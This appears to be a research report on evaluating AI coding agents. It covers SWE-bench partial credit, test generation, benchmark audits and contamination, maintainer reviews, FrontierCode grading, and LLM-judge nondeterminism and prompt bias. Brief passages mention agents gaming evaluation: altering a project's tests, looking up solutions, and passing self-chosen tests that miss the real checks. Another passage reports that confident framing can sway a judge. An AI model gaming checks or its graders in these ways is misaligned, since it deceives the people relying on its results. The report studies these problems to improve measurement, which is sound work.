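SWE-bench reduces each run to pass or fail, although its software records a result for every test. The tests come in two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and should pass after it, so they check the behaviour somebody asked for. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and should still pass afterwards, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything. A finer score uses the fail-to-pass fraction:

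Fail-to-pass fraction = fail-to-pass tests that now pass / all fail-to-pass tests

A patch that fixes seven of ten such tests scores 0.7, even though the task remains unresolved. Pasuksmit and colleagues had asked for such a finer score. Conn repeated the resampling with four ways of recording a run, which shows how much the choice of tests matters.

| What was recorded for each run | Tasks reaching a correlation of 0.50, out of 113 |
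|---|---|
| Fraction of fail-to-pass tests | 22 |
| Fraction of all tests | 15 |
| Pass or fail | 11 |
| Fraction of pass-to-pass tests | 0 |

Using the fail-to-pass fraction doubled the number of informative tasks at no extra cost. The pass-to-pass fraction was useless, presumably because most agents leave nearly all existing behaviour intact, so it hardly varies. Combining the two kinds of test lost part of the benefit. Pass-to-pass tests are still necessary as a separate check for damage to existing behaviour.

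Partial credit helps most on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks written by experienced engineers. Four of the models earned full marks on only 1% to 4% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have barely separated them. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32% to 40%, and one model was clearly ahead of the other three.

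The practical value of a higher fraction is harder to judge. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using the same model, on 183 FeatureBench tasks. The average fail-to-pass fraction rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, but the number of fully solved tasks rose only from two to three. The new configuration clearly had an effect that pass-or-fail scoring would have missed, but it still left 180 tasks unfinished. In a system like HULA, where an engineer can take over the code and complete it, a patch that passes more tests may save work, but it may also take longer to repair than to replace, and the fraction doesn't distinguish these cases.

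A patch that passes half the tests hasn't necessarily done half the task, because tests don't represent equal amounts of work. Several tests may check the same thing, and one may check five things at once. Suppose a feature for deleting several records together has nine tests for the confirmation window and one that checks that only the selected records disappear. A patch could pass 90% of these tests and still delete records the user hadn't selected. Conversely, an almost finished patch can fail every test because of one misnamed function. In Conn's case study, one task went from passing none of its 48 tests to passing 46 after a change in instructions. Across all eight tasks, the net gain from the first version to the last was 14 tests out of 411.

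Vrdoljak and colleagues deal with this by having each task's author assign a weight to each requirement. The author can also mark some requirements as essential, and a patch that misses one can't score above a cap such as 0.60. A patch that breaks an absolute rule, for instance by altering the project's own tests, scores zero. This seems a sensible way to score unfinished work, but an engineer who knows the code has to think through every task, which brings back much of the labour that made testing expensive.

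### Letting the agent run less code

Lin and colleagues examined whether agents need to run as much code as they do. In the 7,745 published records they studied, the average number of test runs per task ranged from two to 19, depending on the agent and model. These averages couldn't show what the runs contributed, so the researchers set up a controlled experiment.

The experiment used 200 tasks, the first 100 each from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, which are both subsets of SWE-bench. Three agents attempted each task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the first condition, the agent was told not to run the project's code, and the project's dependencies were missing. The second and third conditions allowed one and three test runs, respectively. In the fourth, the agent could run anything but was reminded that each run had a cost. The fifth had no restrictions.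 The table compares the first and fifth conditions.

| Agent and task set | Resolved without running code | Resolved with no restrictions | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56.4% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62.3% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 0.9% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26.3% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 67.7% |

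For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the ban lowered the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. It cut Claude Code's token use by more than half but Codex's only a little, because Codex used many tokens whether or not it ran anything. Allowing a small number of test runs wasn't a safe compromise, since Codex resolved fewer of the Lite tasks with one test run (68%) than with none.

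This is partly because the agents often didn't need the help. The commercial agents finished more than half of the tasks with a single edit, and when they succeeded they nearly always found the right files with or without running code. The feedback was also misleading. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed under both extremes and where it had tested its own patch. Claude Code's chosen tests had passed in 65 of 80 such cases, and Codex's in all 52, but those tests didn't check what the official ones did.

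The lack of a significant difference doesn't mean there is no difference. With 100 tasks in each row, the resolve rates for Claude Code and Codex are uncertain by up to about ten points either way. The researchers also looked for evidence that the two rates were within five points of each other, and found it in only one of the six rows (Codex on Verified). Most of the table is compatible with a real loss of three or four points. When the researchers blocked test commands in the software, instead of just telling Claude Code not to use them, it resolved 63% of the Verified tasks, compared with 67% with no restrictions.

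The tasks also came from well-known Python projects whose fixes had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Lin and colleagues found that few of the patches written with and without execution were identical (24% for Claude Code and 1% for Codex), which is evidence against word-for-word recall. They also point out that the model in OpenCode finished its training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak reassurance, because Verified is a selection from the 2023 benchmark, and the fixes were on GitHub before that. Running the program might matter more on private code that a model has never seen, but the study can't settle this.

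The experiment still relied on tests, since the researchers ran the official ones on the final patches to find out whether they worked. A company whose agent never ran code could do without test environments in everyday use, but it would still need them to check that this restriction was a good idea. The alternative is to trust an LLM judge to score the patch against a written rubric without running it. The restriction also has to be the same in the evaluation and the product, because an agent that can run code is effectively a different agent from one that can't.

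### Generating the tests

None of these savings reduces the $73,800 cost of writing tests. Generating the tests with language models would, and the models can produce them quickly. The difficulty is the oracle, the part of a test that determines the right answer. Choosing an input, such as a $100 order for a discount function, is easy, but somebody still has to know whether the answer should be $90 or $85. If a model works this out by reading faulty code, it will write a test that treats the faulty result as correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, describes the oracle problem as a central, unsolved challenge.

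Many generated tests don't compile or run, and others fail because their expected results are wrong. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about 80% of generated tests compiled and roughly half failed, probably mostly because of wrong expected results. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had better results with four newer models, which wrote 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. About 20% of the tests didn't run successfully, and wrong expected results accounted for 15.6% of test failures.

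The tests that did run focused on ordinary use. They covered true-or-false inputs more than 93% of the time, but missing values in only 35% of the cases where these were relevant, and negative numbers in 24%. They rarely checked error-handling code. Human testers have the same habit, but it is a serious weakness in a test meant to judge an agent's patch, because a hasty fix is likely to break on unusual inputs.

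Those studies tested code that already existed. To score an agent, the tests must distinguish good patches from bad ones, including patches that look nothing like the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agent-written tests do this, using 619 tasks and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. The official tests had passed 27,749 of these patches and failed the rest. Twelve agent configurations wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on every patch.

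| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

To count in the last column, tests must fail on the original code, pass with the reference patch, and correctly accept or reject every other patch. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, at 9.2%. Its tests caught most wrong patches but also rejected half of the correct ones.

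One of its tests, for a bug in the web server Caddy, shows how this happens. Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. The generated test failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference patch, as it should. However, it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error message if the setting was empty, which they don't. The original report mentioned neither point. The generated test accepted only 49% of the correct patches.

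For a team comparing two versions of an agent, such errors shrink any real improvement. If the tests accept a share a of correct patches and a share w of wrong ones, then

measured gain = true gain × (a − w)

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of wrong ones, so a true gain of two points could appear as only about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accept many more of the correct patches but also more of the wrong ones, and the same gain would appear as about one point. The calculation assumes that both versions' patches are equally easy to judge, which may not be true. If one version writes code in a style that the tests are more likely to accept, it will appear better even if its patches are correct no more often.

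These figures probably exaggerate the problem for everyday work. Lu and colleagues removed tasks on which all their trial models could easily reproduce the fault, and a perfect result required correct verdicts on an average of more than 130 patches per task. Their labels come from the official tests, which also have flaws.

Generated tests are more useful when the model can see the reference patch and a person checks the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used the reference patches to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which a new test required some detail of the reference patch, and corrected or removed those tests. They describe this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of valid patches that such tests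 would reject.

Atlassian could have tried something similar, because each of its 369 internal tasks came with a human-written reference patch. A model could propose tests, and software could keep only those that failed before the patch and passed after it. An engineer would then review the remaining tests. If the review took 20 minutes per task, compared with two hours to write the tests, the labour would cost about $12,300 instead of $73,800. The 20 minutes is a guess and may be optimistic, because the engineer would have to notice tests that imposed requirements nobody had asked for, as in the Caddy test, and think of unusual inputs the model had missed.

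## What does a passed test leave unproved?

Some wrong patches pass human-written tests and some correct ones fail them, as also happens with generated tests. These errors carry over into any LLM judge that a team checks against the tests, as Atlassian's team did.

### Weak tests and over-specific tests

Suppose an online shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more and a $5 charge on the rest. An agent writes this function, and a test checks it on two orders:

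```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(80) == 0
    assert shipping(20) == 5
```

The test passes, but a customer who spends exactly $50 still pays $5 for shipping, because the agent wrote `>` instead of `>=`. A weak test like this one tries too few inputs to catch the mistake. To catch it, somebody has to think of testing exactly $50 and add one line, `assert shipping(50) == 0`.

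Now suppose a second task asks for a `ValueError` (a standard Python error) whenever the total is negative:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative order total")
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def test_negative_total():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="total must be positive"):
        shipping(-1)
```

A function can do what the task required and still fail a test that checks for a differently worded message. Such a test is over-specific because it requires a detail of the original author's solution that the task description doesn't include.

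Weak tests raise an agent's resolve rate and over-specific tests lower it. A benchmark with many of both could give a roughly correct resolve rate while misclassifying many individual patches.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In its 2026 audit, OpenAI started with the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

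| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any serious fault | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

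The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated a rate of 5% to 10%. If no agent could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest score an agent could fairly earn would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

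The audit was also poorly suited to finding weak tests. Weak tests let wrong patches pass, so their tasks tend to look solved, and OpenAI would have skipped those tasks when choosing what to audit.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, depend on a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

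OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix from a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word and named the file it came from. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the fix. These are selected examples, and OpenAI does not estimate how many points memory adds to a score.

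Contamination makes over-specific tests more harmful. A model that works out its own correct fix for the Pylint task will probably fail, while one that memorized the name `get_annotation` from GitHub can pass, so two models that program equally well can get different scores.

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

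SWE-bench Verified is still useful to researchers because people have published many patches for it along with their test results. In November 2026, Gerek and colleagues used 7,291 of these patches to check a new kind of LLM judge. However, the benchmark has little use left for ranking the best models.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

To find out what tests let through, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four open-source maintainers to examine patches that had passed. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. Two of the four work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and SWE-bench Verified includes tasks from all three projects.

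The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would in an ordinary review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, and mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches.

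METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% human baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would still have declined to merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on test results, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

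The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That range would adjust a raw 34% to somewhere between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to explain the gap.

Surprisingly, maintainers rejected almost a third of the code their own projects had merged. This may be partly because standards change over the years and the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally see. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections must have been small. METR therefore tried a more lenient rule, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

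The maintainers recorded a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which are style problems the tests weren't written to check. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, and the tests were too weak to catch these failures.

The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Judged by the tests alone, Opus 4 would have looked clearly better at producing finished work.

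Some of METR's choices helped the models. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more trusting, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. But each model had a single attempt, while human authors normally revise their work after a review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. (HULA's teams merged 59% of its pull requests, but an engineer had already decided that each of those was worth submitting.)

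The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. It ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing and may just have been strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading method, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) keeps most of it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

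| What the benchmark checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names the agent chose |
| The project still builds and follows its style rules | Commands such as compilers and linters |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | They must fail on the original code |
| The change stays within its scope | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with an LLM check |
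| The code is readable and fits the project | An LLM judge applies a criterion written for the task |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the change over it, or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise:

Score = weight of the criteria satisfied / weight of all criteria

One task shows how a blocker can catch what a test of behaviour would miss. The task requires a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the others would stay on the screen. The task's criteria classify bypassing the helper as a blocker.

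FrontierCode also tests its own grading by submitting a deliberately wrong solution, to expose weak criteria, and a valid solution unlike the reference, to expose over-specific ones. Adapting the hidden tests would fix a case like the Pylint task, since a model could change the imported name and leave the real checks alone. The agent can also look up an answer while it works, so version 1.1 gave zero to runs flagged for consulting pages that contained the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

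Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a task describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in closely related code, a thorough agent is expected to fix both.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 49.1%, when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points on lesser criteria, so the score is not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker is probably higher than the score.

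The standard may also be stricter than the one real maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the merged versions. A score of 49.1% would be much easier to interpret alongside a score for the original human changes.

Few companies could afford to copy the method. At $100 an hour, 40 hours of work per task would cost $4,000, so a set as large as Atlassian's, with 369 tasks, would cost nearly $1.5 million. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. LLM judges apply some of the criteria, so part of the score depends on the kind of judge that HULA's team had so much trouble with.

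### What tests do well

Reading a patch can't fully replace a test, which runs the code and records what happens. Gerek and colleagues examined cases where test results and their judge disagreed, and traced some to tests that didn't match the task. In others, the judge had missed a defect that stopped the code from running, which is about the easiest fault for a test to detect.

Unlike HULA's judge, tests also give repeatable results as long as the environment stays the same. OpenAI found that the wrong operating system or Python version could make some of the original SWE-bench tests fail even when the code was correct.

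When a test is wrong, people can usually find out why. The fault in the Pylint task is one imported name, which anyone with the code can check. Audits are also getting easier. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had AI agents inspect each suspicious task's code and run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers identified 249. The agents did worst on weak tests. Engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, so an audit that relies on agents may still miss faults that inflate a coding agent's score.

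A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches across 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI looked among the most suspicious tasks, and a faulty test can still reject bad patches. METR's sample was also small and not random, so the true rate could be nearly 20%.

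### Using test results to calibrate a judge

A team calibrates an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with answers the team already trusts. HULA's team used test results, and its judge had an F1 score of 0.67 against them. A passed test shows that the patch gave the expected results on the inputs somebody chose. Agreement with the tests therefore shows that a judge can predict this behaviour, which is useful, but not that it can recognise code a maintainer would merge.

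The difference can be large. Imagine a judge that predicts maintainers' decisions perfectly, and suppose that they would merge half of the patches that pass the tests and none that fail. The judge approves only mergeable patches, so measured against the tests its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

This perfect judge of mergeability would get the same F1 as HULA's judge. HULA's judge almost certainly reached that score differently, since in the 2024 results it approved far more patches than passed the tests. But F1 alone can't distinguish a judge that is too lenient from one with higher standards than the tests.

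Agreement between the judge and the tests can also be inflated. HULA's judge graded patches by how closely they resembled the reference, and over-specific tests also favour patches that resemble it. If both reject a correct but unusual patch, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Contamination could also inflate agreement, because a judge that saw SWE-bench Verified's fixes in training might recognise correct patches there but do worse on a company's private code.

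A team can reduce these problems by leaving out tasks with known faults and choosing tasks newer than the judge's training data. Its own engineers would also need to review a sample of the patches that passed, because the test results can't show how many of those the judge should reject.

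## Why does an LLM judge give different verdicts on the same code?

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same patch when a team repeats the identical request, rewords the prompt around the code, or switches to another judge model. Atlassian's team added a second judge model between its two papers and probably encountered more than one of these effects. Other researchers have since measured how large each effect can be, though mostly on chat answers and short programs, which are simpler than a company's patches.

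### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. When the temperature is above zero, the software picks at random according to these probabilities, so if a judge gives the grade "2" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%, its grade will vary from one request to the next. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same verdict every time.

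An LLM judge often gives different verdicts on the same code because the probabilities it calculates vary slightly between runs. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at every step and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Models keep more digits, but they also perform billions of additions, so rounding can still change the result.

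The order in which the numbers are added depends on other people's requests. A provider's server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. With a small batch, the graphics processor (GPU) may split one long sum between several processing units and combine the parts, while with a larger batch each unit may compute whole sums by itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason that model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The same set of requests would produce the same results again, but users can't control which requests other people send.

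A rounding difference changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once the model has written a different token, it continues from there and the texts diverge. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

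Judges often write an explanation before their verdict, so a small difference in wording early in the explanation can change the verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this problem was especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. The number and version of the GPUs also affected the output.

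Expert routing may be another cause. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, so other users' tokens could cause one of the judge's tokens to go to a different expert. That could change the calculation by far more than a rounding error. Outsiders can't check whether this happens in a commercial judge.

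### What deterministic inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the model ran more slowly, and a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, slowed it by 34% on average. SGLang can also fix the random draws for each request, which makes the output repeatable above temperature zero. At the time, its deterministic mode didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models.

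The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), 11 requests ran simultaneously, and the only one that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, which processes each prompt separately and then fills every batch up to the same size with dummy entries, so that the ordinary fast calculations divide the work the same way each time. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed-order calculations and 32.6 with the dummy entries. Repeatable output is guaranteed only while the hardware, software and configuration stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the software for scheduling requests and storing earlier results has to behave consistently too.

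A company can use these methods if it runs an open model on its own servers. If it calls a commercial model over the internet, as Atlassian's team did with GPT-4, it can use them only if the provider offers them.

Making an LLM judge deterministic makes its scores reproducible, but no more reliable for comparing two versions of a coding agent. Suppose a judge would give a borderline patch a 2 on 60% of readings and a 3 on the rest. A deterministic judge gives it the same one of those grades every time. But two versions of an agent usually write different patches, and each new borderline patch gets its own arbitrary grade. The main benefit of determinism is that an unchanged patch keeps its grade.

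### How often verdicts flip

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts still vary at temperature zero when the judge model stays the same. Four judges assessed stored answers from ten models, each judging every answer ten times. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 benchmarks, the judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, they graded each answer from 1 to 10.

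The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the judge's verdicts on the same item differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if a judge gives one verdict in *a* runs and another verdict in the rest,

Flip rate for the item = a × (10 − a) / 45

An item's flip rate is 20% if one run's verdict differs from the rest, and 56% if the verdicts split evenly. The table shows the average over all items, most of which never flipped.

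| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard items. On those items, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. That rate was similar for the other judges, so the judges differed mostly in how many items had changing verdicts.

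These flips hardly affected Gemini's overall rankings. Its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, although two nearly equal models lower in the AlpacaEval ranking swapped places in four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings varied more, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Gemini's rankings could stay stable because flips in opposite directions cancel out over hundreds of items. That is enough to rank ten quite different models, but Atlassian's team wanted to detect gains of 1 to 2%. At Gemini's Arena-Hard flip rate, judging the same 369 patches twice would give different verdicts on about 18. Each difference is equally likely to raise or lower the total, so the typical net change is √18, or about four patches. That is 1.2% of the set, roughly the size of the gains the team wanted to detect. The typical change would be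 less than one patch at Claude Haiku 4.5's rate and about six at Claude Sonnet 4.5's AlpacaEval rate.

This calculation assumes that verdicts on code flip as often as verdicts on chat answers, but the rate for code could be higher or lower. Ayyagari used general chat benchmarks, ran all four judges on Google Cloud, and gave Gemini the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed. The experiment also didn't switch off caching, so the provider may have returned some saved replies instead of running the model again. The true flip rates may therefore be higher, and Haiku may be less consistent than it appears.

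*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for code. It used three judging methods, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score programs from 0 to 5, and ran each method five times. Agreement between runs was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Asking the model for a score in a single step gave an alpha of 0.87, and having it list the faults before scoring gave 0.74. The most elaborate method, in which an agent investigates the program with tools and several judges then discuss it, gave only 0.52. Each extra step is another point at which the runs can diverge. As in Ayyagari's study, the overall results varied much less between runs than the individual scores did.

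### How the prompt changes the verdict

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how LLM judges of code react to changes in the prompt. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to tasks that involved writing code, repairing code or writing tests. Each pair had one correct answer and one wrong one, and the judge had to pick the better answer. Two of the judges were small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, with roughly three and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The third was an unspecified version of GPT.

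First, the researchers gave each judge the same prompt twice. Two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time.

| Judge | Same verdict twice, code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |

These judges were much less consistent than Ayyagari's, but the open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so much of their variation probably came from random sampling. GPT was also less consistent on harder problems, repeating its verdict on 93% of the easy code-generation pairs and 78% of the hard ones.

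The researchers then added a short note to the prompt describing the two answers, without changing either. In the sentiment version, the note described the first answer's author as communicating "in a confident, constructive tone" and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation.

| Note about the first answer | Judge correct when the first answer was right | Judge correct when the second answer was right |
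|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision of a draft | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first answer in 92.6% of cases when that answer was right and 91.6% when it was wrong, so the code had almost no influence on the verdict. Yet the judge became more consistent, giving the same verdict twice on 86% of pairs instead of 59%. A team that checked only for consistency would have considered this an improvement.

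The order of the answers mattered even without a note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the correct answer came first, while Qwen3-4B did better when it came second (75.4% accuracy on code generation, compared with 67.5% when it came first). The note about tone also affected Qwen3-4B, but much less strongly. It raised the model's accuracy from 67.5% to 76.4% when the first answer was correct and lowered it from 75.4% to 66.9% when the second was.

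Larger models may well be less affected by such notes, but the GPT results only partly settle this. GPT was also sensitive to irrelevant information. When the note about tone accompanied a correct first answer, GPT's accuracy on code generation rose from 80.0% to 88.9%. Another note, which credited the first answer with rich formatting and "engaging trivia", cut its accuracy on test generation from 77.5% to 61.0%. To save money, however, the researchers tested the notes on GPT only with the correct answer first. The rise to 88.9% could therefore mean that GPT judged the code better, but the small models' results suggest that it was more inclined to pick the first answer.

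A coding agent's own output can contain signals similar to the notes in the judge's prompt. A new version of the agent might write more confident comments or call its patch a "refined solution", and its score could then rise even if its code was no better. The experiment tested notes only in the judge's instructions, so it doesn't show how strongly comments inside a patch would affect the verdict. As a precaution, a team could remove comments and summaries before judging whether the code works, and assess the quality of that text separately.

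### How much judges differ from one another

Switching to a different judge can change the results more than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked about 18% of model pairs in the opposite order from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 29% in the opposite order from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which one model was expected to do better, for instance because its maker marketed it as the stronger model. Twelve of these expectations held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

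Some of this disagreement may come from judges favouring models from their own family. Gemini was the only judge to place Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Another possible explanation is that judges differ in how harshly they mark unfinished answers, since about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off by a length limit.

Judges also use the same scale differently. The average MT-Bench grade for the same answers ranged from 7.64 to 9.58, depending on the judge. With Wang and colleagues' single-step method, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 1,632 programs an average of 2.36 out of 5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 1.81. A score change caused by switching judges could therefore easily be mistaken for a change in the agent's performance. The safest precaution is to keep the old patches and have the new judge grade them again. This also helps when a provider replaces a model without changing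 its name.

### What makes verdicts steadier

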